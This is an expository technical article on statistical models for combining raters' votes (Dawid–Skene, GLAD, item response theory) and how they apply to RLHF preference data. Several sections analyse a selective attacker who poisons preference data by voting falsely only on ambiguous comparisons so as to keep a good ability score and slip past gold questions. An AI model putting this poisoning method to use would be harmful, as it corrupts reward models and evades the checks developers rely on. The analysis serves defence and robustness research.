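# Item difficulty models and attacks concentrated on ambiguous comparisons

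## Preference comparisons, disagreement and rater reliability

An item difficulty model is a statistical method that combines several people's judgements of the same items by estimating both how able each person is and how hard each item was to judge. It comes from educational testing, where a wrong answer may mean that the pupil is weak or that the question is hard. Researchers later applied it to crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many people to label photographs, sentences or medical records when nobody knows the right labels. When people disagree about an item, the model can attribute the disagreement to the item's difficulty, so a person who votes dishonestly only where honest people already disagree may keep a good ability score. Whether this works, and how much damage it does, matters for language models in particular because developers train them on human votes.

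The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater (any person who labels items) sees a prompt and two responses to it and says which response is better. Each such pair is a comparison, and anything a rater labels is an item. The developer uses many of these votes to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Companies still buy such votes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection among the jobs that workers do for the company through data work platforms.

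The Bradley–Terry formula usually links votes to scores. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73 and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the votes in the dataset as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include who cast each vote, so a false vote counts as much as an honest one unless the developer removes it or gives it less weight.

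### Why honest raters disagree

Developers buy several votes on the same comparison to catch bad ones, but the number of raters per item, called the redundancy, is low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the public datasets MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five raters each. Raters in MultiPref choose the response they prefer, or call a tie, and say whether the preference is slight or significant. Raters in HelpSteer2 score each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores is treated as a preference. Even after Zhang and colleagues set aside the comparisons on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference, raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2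 comparisons, each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better.

Some disagreement between raters comes from error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, uneven expertise and interface design among the influences on human judgements, and a rater may miss a false statement in a fluent answer. When Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by cause, errors in the responses, which some raters overlook or forgive, contributed to 14% of the cases from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Differences in taste were more common, with raters disagreeing over the answer's length in 38% and 44% of cases and over its layout in 20% and 32%. These shares overlap because raters can disagree about one comparison for several reasons, and they come from small samples that the researchers coded by hand.

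Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. About a fifth of the disagreements in both datasets arose because the prompt had two sensible readings and each response followed a different one. The question raters are asked can be just as unclear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, and each of them can vote with perfect consistency. Raters' values also differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM study, which found that the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries depended on the person and the context.

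Lastly, two responses may be so nearly equal that a rater has no preference and picks one only because an answer is required. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many votes are like this and carry no information. Their evidence comes more from ratings of harm than from paired comparisons, but it is relevant to any attempt to score raters. When they dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

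A comparison is ambiguous, or hard, when honest raters split close to evenly on it, whatever the cause. Four votes that divide two against two look the same whether the raters were tired, had different tastes or were comparing equally good responses. Most methods for combining votes still assume that each item has one correct answer, the latent truth, which nobody observes and the method must infer. This assumption is convenient but false for comparisons that depend on taste, where the closest thing to a latent truth is the answer that a majority of reliable raters would give.

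### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

Zhang and colleagues describe majority vote as the standard way to turn several votes into one training label. Its weakness is that it gives every rater the same weight. If three raters answer correctly 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyze an extreme case in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. If the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the size of the crowd, the accuracy of majority vote approaches that of a coin toss as the crowd grows. A method that identifies the experts still gets nearly every item right.

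The Dawid–Skene model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to combine patient histories taken by several doctors when no one knew the patient's true answers. The full model gives each rater a table of error rates, with one entry for each combination of true answer and given answer. The simplest, "one-coin" version gives each rater a single accuracy p, the probability that a vote is correct, which is the same for every item. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, advise using a single accuracy per rater when the categories have no natural order, as when people choose between two consumer brands. Response A and response B also have no natural order.

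If each rater's accuracy p were known, each vote would multiply the odds of the answer it favours by p/(1 − p). This factor is 9 for a rater with accuracy 0.9, 1.5 at 0.6, and 1 at 0.5, so a guesser's vote changes nothing. Accuracies could in turn be estimated by counting each rater's correct votes if the true answers were known. When neither is known, expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates both by alternating between them. It starts with a guess at the answers, scores the raters against that guess, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats.

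Take three raters, X, Y and Z, who vote on four comparisons.

| Comparison | X | Y | Z | Share of votes for A | Probability of A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 3 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | A | B | B | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Estimated accuracy | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.58 | | |

The vote shares serve as the initial answer probabilities. The maximisation step estimates each rater's accuracy as the average current probability of the answers he or she gave. X's answers have probabilities of 1 on the first comparison, 0.67 on the second, 0.67 on the third (where X voted B) and 0.33 on the fourth, an average of 0.67. Y averages 0.75 and Z 0.58. The expectation step then recomputes the answer probabilities from those accuracies. A vote from X, Y or Z now multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 2, 3 or 1.4 respectively. On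 comparison 2, X and Y favour A and Z favours B, so the odds of A are 2 × 3 / 1.4, or about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 0.81. On comparison 4, Y and Z favour B and X favours A, so the odds of B are 3 × 1.4 / 2, or 2.1 to 1. Majority vote treats both comparisons alike, as two-to-one splits. After one round of EM, the answer to comparison 2 is clearly more certain because the lone dissenter, Z, is the weakest rater. When a probability of this kind is used in training in place of a single chosen answer, it is called a soft label.

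The procedure can go wrong if it runs for more rounds on this table. Z's estimated accuracy falls below one half in the second round, and from then on Z's votes count in reverse. By the fourth round, the probability of B on comparison 4 has dropped to 0.38, so the model favours X's answer over that of the other two. Four items are far too few to estimate three accuracies reliably. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) explains that each round makes the observed votes more probable under the model, but even with plenty of data the sequence can end at a solution that is only locally the best, so the starting point matters. An accuracy estimate that reaches exactly 0 or 1 stays there, so Gao and Zhou keep every estimate slightly inside those limits.

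Counting votes in reverse also protects the model from a rater who always gives the wrong answer. Such a rater has an accuracy near zero, and once the model has learned this, the lies are as informative as honest votes. Passonneau and Carpenter make this point in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* and add that if too many raters lie, the model can no longer tell the truth from the lies. They found no sign of adversarial labelling in any data they had collected, but the task was labelling word senses, where few people have a motive to cheat.

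### The assumption of equal difficulty

The one-coin model gives each rater a single accuracy, which implies that a rater is as likely to be right on one item as on the next. Han and colleagues call the assumption of equal difficulty "typically erroneous". It does most harm when raters see different items. Suppose that a good rater is right on 95% of easy comparisons and 70% of hard ones, and a poor rater on 85% and 55%. If the good rater receives 80 hard comparisons and 20 easy ones, and the poor rater the reverse, the good rater gets 75 of 100 right and the poor rater 79. Even if it infers every answer correctly, the model will rank the poor rater higher and give that rater's votes more weight, including on hard comparisons, where the poor rater is barely better than chance.

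Gao and Zhou give a related case in which the model does worse than majority vote. Half the raters are right 80% of the time on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, and the other half do the opposite. The model estimates rater accuracy mainly from the common items, so it gives most of the weight to the raters who are good at those. It then applies the same weights to the rare items, where these raters are guessing. Majority vote does better here because it weights all raters equally, and its error shrinks exponentially as raters are added.

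Hard items also break the assumption that raters err independently given the true answer. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. A model that treats agreement as evidence of accuracy will overestimate the accuracy of such raters. The natural fix is to give each item its own difficulty, as Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues did with their model GLAD in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. A mistake on a hard item then lowers a rater's estimated accuracy only slightly, which protects good raters but may also protect dishonest ones.

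### The attacker

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an attacker who works as a rater and can choose which of two responses to mark as better, but cannot change the responses or the prompt. They call this arguably the most realistic way to corrupt preference data. Their attacker can also plan using the whole labelled dataset, which an ordinary rater does not have. The attacker who matters here is weaker. This is a malicious rater, or someone who has taken over an honest rater's account, who votes on whatever comparisons the platform serves without choosing them or seeing anyone else's votes. This attacker can still guess which comparisons will divide honest raters, because it is easy to recognise a long answer paired with a short one, or a refusal paired with a compliant reply. Accomplices may help by agreeing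 beforehand how to vote.

A selective attacker votes honestly on clear comparisons but, on ambiguous ones, votes falsely or always in one chosen direction, for instance for whichever response is more favourable to a certain company. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), earlier studies of corrupted preference data typically modelled random noise rather than an adversary who picks which comparisons to corrupt.

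Under the one-coin model, an attacker who targets only ambiguous comparisons can keep a good ability score, depending on how he votes on them. Suppose 30% of comparisons are ambiguous, and an honest rater is right on 95% of the clear ones and half of the ambiguous ones, for an overall accuracy of about 0.82. An attacker who matches the honest rater on clear comparisons but gets every ambiguous one wrong has an accuracy of about 0.67, low enough to lose much of his weight and perhaps attract notice. If he instead always votes in a chosen direction on the ambiguous comparisons, and that direction matches the inferred truth half the time, his accuracy stays at 0.82. When the model also estimates difficulty, the attacker who is always wrong on ambiguous comparisons may keep a good score too, and accomplices may make this easier because their votes help decide which items look hard.

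An attacker with a good score may still be detectable. One check on raters is the gold question, an item with a known answer mixed in among the others. Collectors tend to pick gold questions whose answers are beyond dispute, and a selective attacker votes honestly on those, so the check fails unless some gold questions are hard. The votes may also show a lean in one direction that honest raters do not share, or pairs of raters who agree on hard comparisons more often than their skill would explain.

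An attack concentrated on ambiguous comparisons could do little harm or a lot. When honest raters split evenly on a comparison, its label is close to a coin toss even without an attacker, so a wrong vote destroys little information. But because the honest votes cancel out, they also do nothing to counter an attack. If the attacker's votes all lean the same way, the reward model may learn that lean as a preference. Raters disagree on somewhere between a quarter and two fifths of comparisons, so the attacker has many opportunities.

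## How GLAD estimates rater ability and item difficulty

Whitehill and colleagues built GLAD, the Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, to combine paid strangers' labels for large collections of images. Each image belongs to one of two classes, such as smiling or not smiling. A comparison also has two classes, since either response A or response B is better. Researchers still use the model. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it as a way to combine labels from several language models.

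### The formula

GLAD gives each rater i an ability α_i and each item j an inverse difficulty β_j. The probability that the rater's vote matches the latent truth depends only on the product of the two:

P(rater i is right on item j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i β_j)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of a correct vote equal α_i β_j. The table gives the resulting probabilities for a few values.

| Ability α | Hard item, β = 0.1 | Middling item, β = 1 | Clear item, β = 3 |
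|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

β must be positive, and the paper treats 1/β as the difficulty. As β approaches zero, even the best rater has a 50% chance of being right. As β grows without limit, anyone with positive ability always answers correctly. Ability can take any value. A rater with α = 0 guesses on every item, however clear it is, and a very large α means that the rater is always right. A rater with negative ability is wrong more often than right. At the extreme, this rater can tell the two classes apart perfectly and always reports the opposite, out of malice or because of a misunderstanding. The paper calls every rater with negative ability adversarial.

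The GLAD documentation for peerannot, a current Python package (*Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties*), calls β the task difficulty, which can mislead users because a large β means an easy task.

Because GLAD only multiplies α and β, difficulty changes the slope of the curve of accuracy against ability but never shifts it sideways. Wullschleger and colleagues point out that the midpoint of every item's curve therefore stays at zero ability. This means a rater with positive ability is never worse than chance on any item. Additive models from educational testing subtract difficulty from ability, so a mediocre pupil can have less than even odds of answering a hard question correctly.

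That rules out items that Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan, in *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, call tricky. On a tricky item, a moderately skilled rater is more likely to choose the wrong answer than a naive rater who guesses. A comparison between a fluent response with a hard-to-spot mistake and a clumsy but correct one might be tricky. If most raters choose the fluent response, GLAD will infer the wrong answer, and the more they agree, the easier it will estimate the comparison to be.

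### Inferring the answers

GLAD uses expectation-maximisation, as the Dawid–Skene model does. In the expectation step (E-step) it holds the abilities and inverse difficulties fixed. A vote by rater i on item j is right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−α_i β_j)) and wrong with the remaining probability, and the ratio of the two is exp(α_i β_j). The vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by that factor. If neither answer is more likely beforehand, taking logarithms and adding up the votes gives

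log-odds of A on item j = β_j × (sum of the abilities of those who voted A − sum of the abilities of those who voted B).

Suppose a rater with ability 1.5 votes for A, and two raters with abilities 0.5 and 0.4 vote for B. The sum in brackets is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, so the model favors A even though most raters chose B. For a clear comparison with β = 3, the log-odds of A are 1.8 and its probability is 0.86. For a hard one with β = 0.2, the log-odds are 0.12 and the probability is 0.53.

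If the prior odds are even, difficulty changes the confidence in an answer but never which answer wins for given abilities, because β is always positive. A developer who trains on the single most probable answer will therefore get the same label from a hard comparison as from a clear one with the same votes, while one who trains on soft labels will get something close to 0.5 for the hard comparison. If the developer starts with a strong expectation that A is better, votes for B on a very hard item may be too weak to overturn it, although the same votes would do so on a clear item. Difficulty also indirectly affects which answer wins, because it affects the estimates of ability.

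### Estimating ability and difficulty

In the maximisation step (M-step) GLAD holds the answer probabilities fixed and adjusts the parameters. Let q_ij be the current probability that rater i's vote on item j was right, which is the probability that the E-step gave to the answer the rater chose. Let s_ij be the probability of a correct vote that the formula predicts from α_i and β_j. Each vote adds q_ij ln(s_ij) + (1 − q_ij) ln(1 − s_ij) to the quantity that GLAD maximises. Its slope with respect to each parameter is

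slope for α_i = sum over the rater's items of β_j × (q_ij − s_ij),

slope for β_j = sum over the item's raters of α_i × (q_ij − s_ij).

A rater's estimated ability goes up if the rater was right more often than the model predicted, with each item weighted by its inverse difficulty. *Distributed Labeling of Massive Datasets* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009), a set of slides on an earlier draft of the model, gives the full derivation and this interpretation. Setting the derivatives to zero yields equations with no closed-form solution, so the program uses gradient ascent to reach a maximum, then returns to the E-step.

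The difference q_ij − s_ij appears in both slopes. When a rater with positive ability casts a vote that looks wrong, the M-step can make that vote more probable by lowering the rater's ability, the item's β, or both. How far each one moves depends on the rater's votes on other items and the other votes on this item.

Suppose we run GLAD on the four comparisons by raters X, Y and Z from the Dawid–Skene example. It starts with an ability of 1 for every rater and an inverse difficulty β of 2.72 for every comparison, the centres of the published priors. On the three contested comparisons, the first E-step gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.94. The M-step then lowers X's ability to 0.65 and Z's to 0.19 and raises Y's to 1.13. The next E-step uses these abilities and the new inverse difficulties.

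| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of X, Y, Z | A, A, A | A, A, B | B, B, A | A, B, B |
| β after one M-step | 4.25 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 1.66 |
| New probability of A | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Comparisons 2, 3 and 4 all have a two-to-one split, but GLAD estimates that comparison 4 is the hardest. The dissenter on comparison 4 is X, who looks fairly able, while the dissenter on comparisons 2 and 3 is Z, who looks close to guessing. The slope for β_j weights each vote by the rater's estimated ability, so dissent from a rater with high estimated ability is stronger evidence that an item is hard.

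Difficulty also determines how much an error lowers the rater's estimated ability. For a rater with ability 1 and items whose answers are certain, the table lists what each vote adds to the slope for the rater's ability.

| β of the item | Predicted chance of a correct vote | Effect of a correct vote | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | +0.07 | −3.93 |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
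| 0.25 | 0.56 | +0.11 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

An error counts against a rater in proportion to β_j times the probability the model gave to a correct vote, which falls toward one half on hard items. For a rater with α = 1, an error on a clear item (β = 4) therefore counts about 75 times as much as one on a hard item (β = 0.1). One error on a clear item outweighs more than fifty correct votes on similar items, while on a hard item one correct vote almost makes up for an error.

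When the answer is inferred from the votes, errors on very hard items affect the ability estimate even less. The probability that the vote was right and the predicted probability are then both close to one half, and the difference between them is roughly proportional to β. Multiplying that difference by β makes the effect on ability roughly proportional to β squared. This protects the ability estimate of a good rater who receives many hard comparisons.

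### Priors and known answers

Before seeing any votes, Whitehill and colleagues assume that rater ability and the logarithm of β each follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Using the logarithm keeps β positive. Under these priors, a rater of average ability is right 94% of the time on a typical item, and about 16% of raters have negative ability. The paper suggests making negative abilities very improbable if most raters are known to be honest.

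Without priors, the votes do not determine the scale or sign of the abilities. Doubling every ability and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every ability together with every inferred answer, which makes honest raters appear to be liars. Wullschleger and colleagues describe the same reversal in additive models and avoid it by choosing the starting point carefully. In GLAD, a prior centred on positive ability favours the solution in which most raters are honest.

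In the M-step, the prior adds 1 − α_i to the slope for ability, as in the code of *python-glad*, a Python implementation. This pulls the estimate towards 1. The pull is weak for a rater with hundreds of votes, but the corresponding pull on β is strong for an item with four votes.

| Votes | β | Predicted accuracy of a rater with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 3.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 to 1 | 1.53 | 0.82 |
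| 2 to 2 | 1.03 | 0.74 |

After a two-to-two split, GLAD still gives an average rater about a 75% chance of being right. A ten-to-ten split would lower β to 0.57 and the predicted accuracy to 64%. With the number of votes per comparison common in preference data, the published priors keep predicted accuracy above chance, so an error still lowers the rater's estimated ability. A wider prior for β would reduce that penalty.

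The developer can also include gold questions by fixing their known answers, which Whitehill and colleagues call clamping. Clamping sets the prior probability of the correct answer so high that no realistic set of votes can overturn it, and the M-step then compares each vote on that item with the known answer. The model still estimates the item's β, so if many raters miss a gold question, its β falls and their errors on it count for less.

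Each pass of GLAD's E-step takes time proportional to the number of items and votes, according to both the slides and the paper. The paper reports that the procedure converged in about ten minutes on a single processor core for a database of a million images.

### Experiments with honest and careless raters

Whitehill and colleagues first tested GLAD on data generated from the model itself. They simulated between 4 and 20 raters labelling 2,000 images, with abilities and difficulties drawn from the priors. The estimates approached the true values as the number of raters grew. GLAD made fewer errors than majority vote, and the difference was largest when each image had few labels. It also labelled many images correctly when most raters had labelled them wrongly.

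Across 50 random starting points for EM, the share of correct answers hardly varied, averaging 85.74% with a standard deviation of 0.024%. Every starting ability lay between 0 and 4, however, so no run began from the reversed interpretation, in which raters lie.

A second simulation tested how much modelling difficulty helps. Fifty raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. All raters were right on the easy images, while on the hard ones good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. Over 20 repetitions, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%.

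The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, which is almost certainly reversed. Majority vote would make almost no errors with 48 good raters out of 50, but with two good raters and 48 bad ones it should get about 10% of the images wrong, which is close to the published figure.

In such a crowd, a bad rater is right on 77% of all images, so a model with a single accuracy per rater multiplies the odds by about 3.3 for each bad rater's vote. On a hard image, the correct factor is only 1.2, and the overweighting lets the 48 bad raters outvote the two good ones. GLAD can learn which images are easy, so a correct vote on them adds almost nothing to a rater's estimated ability, and the ranking of raters comes from the hard images. A method that knew every accuracy in advance would err on about 1.5% of the images, so GLAD achieves much of the possible gain, but not all of it. GLAD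 also had fifty votes on every image, and the data matched its assumption that raters who do well on one hard item do well on others.

GLAD's gains were smaller in tests on real votes. In one test, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, sorted 100 computer-generated figures called Greebles into male and female. Whitehill and colleagues collected ten labels per figure and repeatedly sampled between two and eight of them. GLAD was more accurate than majority vote for every number of labels sampled. Majority vote did worse with even numbers, probably because of ties, which GLAD can break by weighting the raters.

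In the harder test, twenty workers gave 3,572 labels to 160 photographs of smiles, marking them as Duchenne or social. The muscle around the eyes contracts in a Duchenne smile, a sign of real enjoyment, but not in a social smile. Two certified experts supplied the reference answers. GLAD's labels matched the experts' on 125 photographs (78.12%), and majority vote matched on 115 (71.88%). Labeling every smile social would have matched on 102.

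A difference of ten photographs is weak evidence, and a later test by Ruvolo and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, found a smaller one. They fitted the models 100 times, each time after removing a random fifth of the same labels. GLAD's accuracy averaged 75.4% and majority vote's 72.9%. They add that certified experts agree with each other on this task only about 80% of the time, which limits how informative any score against expert labels can be. The researchers' laboratory, MPLab, has published the labels and a script for the original calculation, so others can check it.

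The slides describe a case in which GLAD did no better than majority voting. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the gender of 10,000 faces, and Whitehill and colleagues trained one face classifier on GLAD's labels and another on the majority labels. Both classifiers scored about 88% on the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers suspected that the task was too easy for differences between workers to matter.

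### Experiments with simulated attackers

In their abstract, Whitehill and colleagues call GLAD "robust to both noisy and adversarial labelers", based on tests in which they added artificial raters to the smile data. In the noise test, these raters labelled at random, and the number of their labels rose in steps to 5,000, more than the real workers had supplied. GLAD's accuracy fell much less than that of majority vote. In the adversarial test, the artificial raters tended to give the opposite of the true label. They contributed 250, 500 and then 750 labels, at most 17% of the total. Majority vote became steeply less accurate, while GLAD inferred negative abilities for the artificial raters and reversed their votes.

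The earlier experiments with faces simulated a similar attacker by flipping every label from a random subset of workers. The classifier trained on GLAD's answers held up well until more than about a quarter of the workers had their labels flipped. It then declined, but stayed several percentage points ahead of the classifier trained on majority vote. The test set included only faces on which 90% of the workers had agreed, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy on ambiguous faces.

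Both experiments use the attacker that GLAD can represent most easily, a rater who inverts the answer on every image. This rater fits the formula exactly with one negative α, and each extra lie makes the estimate more certain. The paper's claim therefore does not cover an attacker who lies only on some items. Because β is always positive, α_i β_j has the same sign on every item, so no single ability can describe a rater who is reliably right on some items and reliably wrong on others. If the attacker's correct votes on clear items outweigh the false votes, the estimated ability stays positive and GLAD counts the false votes as sincere.

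## Item-response variants and a version for pairwise comparisons

GLAD multiplies a rater's ability by an item's inverse difficulty. Most models in item response theory (IRT), the statistics of educational testing, subtract difficulty from ability instead. In the Rasch model, a classic example, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues point out in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018) that the Rasch model, unlike a model of raters, starts from known right answers.

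### Ability minus difficulty

Let b_j be the difficulty of item j. A large b means a hard item, whereas a large β in GLAD means an easy one. The additive form is

P(rater i is right on item j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_i − b_j))).

| Ability α | Easy item, b = −2 | Middling item, b = 1 | Hard item, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

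In the additive model, a rater whose ability equals the item's difficulty has even odds of being right. On harder items the odds fall below even and approach zero, whereas in GLAD the odds never fall below even for a rater of positive ability. The additive model can therefore fit raters who are wrong on every hard item without giving them negative abilities.

This changes which answer wins. Suppose a rater with ability 2 votes for B on a comparison, and three raters with ability 0.8 vote for A. Under GLAD, A is more probable whatever the comparison's β, because the abilities of its voters add up to 2.4, against 2 for B. In the additive model with a standard normal prior on b, B has a probability of 0.64. The most likely explanation of the votes is a hard question that only the ablest rater got right. This helps on items that GLAD gets wrong, where a fluent but mistaken response fools most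 people. It also lets one rater with a high estimated ability overrule three others, even if the estimate comes from clear items and the rater is lying on this one.

The additive form also requires the log-odds of a correct vote to differ between any two raters by the same amount on every item. For example, an honest rater with ability 2 is right on 95% of clear comparisons (b = −1) and half of the ambiguous ones (b = 2). An attacker who does equally well on the clear comparisons appears equally able, so the model predicts that he will also be right on half of the ambiguous ones. If he is wrong on all of them, lowering his ability estimate makes the model underpredict his accuracy on clear comparisons, and raising b makes it underpredict the honest raters' accuracy on ambiguous ones. The additive model fits constant error on hard items well only when most raters make the same errors.

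### Discrimination and guessing

Han and colleagues built a general model that adds two more parameters to each item:

P(rater i is right on item j) = λ_j + (1 − λ_j) / (1 + exp(−δ_j (α_i − b_j))).

The discrimination δ_j, which is always positive, determines how sharply the item separates strong raters from weak ones. A rater whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 0.5 is right 62% of the time on an item with δ = 1 and 98% of the time on one with δ = 8. The guessing parameter λ_j, between 0 and 1, sets a floor on every rater's accuracy. A rater with ability 1 is right 5% of the time on an item with b = 4 if λ is zero, but 52% of the time if λ is one half. Han and colleagues centre their prior for λ on one half, so their full model usually has a floor much like GLAD's. The additive model can represent constant error on hard items only if λ is small.

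A high discrimination δ can fit a selective attacker's errors more easily than a high difficulty b can. Suppose an ambiguous comparison has b = 2 and δ = 8. An honest rater with ability 2.2 is right 83% of the time, and an attacker with ability 1.6 is right only 4% of the time. On a clear comparison with b = −1 and δ = 1, they are right 96% and 93% of the time. A modest gap in ability can therefore explain why the attacker fails on nearly every ambiguous comparison. The published prior makes this solution very unlikely, because it puts 95% of its weight on values of δ between about 0.6 and 1.6.

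Han and colleagues also give each rater two abilities, one for items whose true answer is positive and one for items whose true answer is negative. For example, a dentist who reports decay at the faintest shadow catches most real decay but raises many false alarms. In preference data, if A is always the response on the left, two abilities would capture a rater's habit of choosing the left-hand response.

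Fixing some of the parameters gives simpler models. Setting λ = 0, δ = 1 and b = 0 for every item leaves only the two abilities, which gives the Dawid–Skene model. Setting λ = 0 and b = 0, with a single ability per rater, makes the log-odds of a correct vote δ_j α_i, which is GLAD's formula with δ in place of β.

### Fit to real votes

Han and colleagues fitted 18 versions of the model to two datasets. In one, five dentists each examined roughly 4,000 X-rays for early decay. In the other, nearly 200 workers on Mechanical Turk each judged some of about 3,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the first sentence implied the second. The researchers tested the fitted models with posterior predictive checks, in which they simulated new votes from a model and compared the number of positive votes per rater and per item with the real counts. A p-value close to 0.5 means that the simulated counts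 look like the real ones, and a p-value close to zero means that the model rarely produces counts like the real ones.

| Item parameters in the model | X-rays, votes per rater | X-rays, votes per item | Sentences, votes per rater | Sentences, votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dawid–Skene) | 0.462 | below 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
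| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.120 | 0.010 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Discrimination only, one ability per rater (GLAD's formula) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The researchers count only the three models that include difficulty and two abilities per rater as passing on the X-rays, though calling 0.010 a pass for the fullest one is generous. Dawid–Skene reproduces how often each dentist reported decay but predicts too many X-rays with split votes, because the dentists' errors were concentrated on the hard X-rays.

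No model reproduced the votes per item on the sentence pairs. Dawid–Skene and the two models with difficulty but no guessing passed the check on votes per rater, all with p-values near 0.02. Of the three, Dawid–Skene best predicted the votes left out of the fit. Han and colleagues note that this crowd had many more raters, who each rated far fewer items, and that more of them voted at random.

Better fit also brought little gain in prediction on the X-rays. The fullest model gave each held-out vote only about 0.4% more probability on average than Dawid–Skene did. Another version of the paper, *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, ranks the model with difficulty and discrimination first in prediction on both datasets, so the ranking of the item models seems to depend on how the researchers fitted them. The narrow prior on δ may have hurt the results for GLAD's formula.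 GLAD's own prior lets β range from about 0.4 to 19, which leaves much more room for items on which everyone guesses.

### Ruling out adversarial raters

GLAD relies on its prior to avoid the reversed solution, in which honest raters appear to be liars. Han and colleagues use a strict constraint instead. They write the ability on positive items as

α_pos = −α_neg + ln(1 + exp(t)),

where t can be any number. The logarithm is always positive, so the two accuracies on an item of average difficulty always add up to more than 100%. A rater who is right on 40% of positive items and 60% of negative ones sits exactly on the boundary, since he gives a positive answer 40% of the time whatever the truth. Han and colleagues call such a rater spammy. The constraint allows raters to come as close to that boundary as the data require but never to cross it.

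A rater who inverts every answer does violate the constraint. The constrained model can at best treat him as a guesser and ignore his votes, whereas GLAD recovers information by reversing them. In the 2024 paper, Han and colleagues therefore warn against the constraint when the crowd mixes adversarial and cooperative raters, and they describe crowds with an adversarial majority as an open problem. They defend the constraint for ordinary crowdsourcing, where random voting is more common than deliberate lying.

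The constraint does not exclude a selective attacker, because his votes on clear items give him two high abilities, well inside the permitted region. Among malicious raters, it excludes only those who lie on most items. It also does not ensure that raters perform above chance on hard items. A rater with both abilities equal to 1 easily satisfies the constraint but is right only 12% of the time on an item with b = 3 and no guessing.

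### Comparisons with a scale for each rater

A small change to the Bradley–Terry formula gives each rater i a scale γ_i:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_i (r(A) − r(B)))).

A correct vote is one for the response with the higher score, and its log-odds are γ_i times the size of the score gap. This has the same form as GLAD, with the rater's scale γ_i as the ability and the size of the gap as β.

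*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistical side, describes giving each rater a parameter of this kind, which it calls a "rationality parameter", as a common way to model differences between raters. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes methods that estimate the scales and scores together, both for Bradley–Terry and for the closely related Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. Votes from a rater with a very small scale are almost random and count for little, while a rater with a large scale has more influence.

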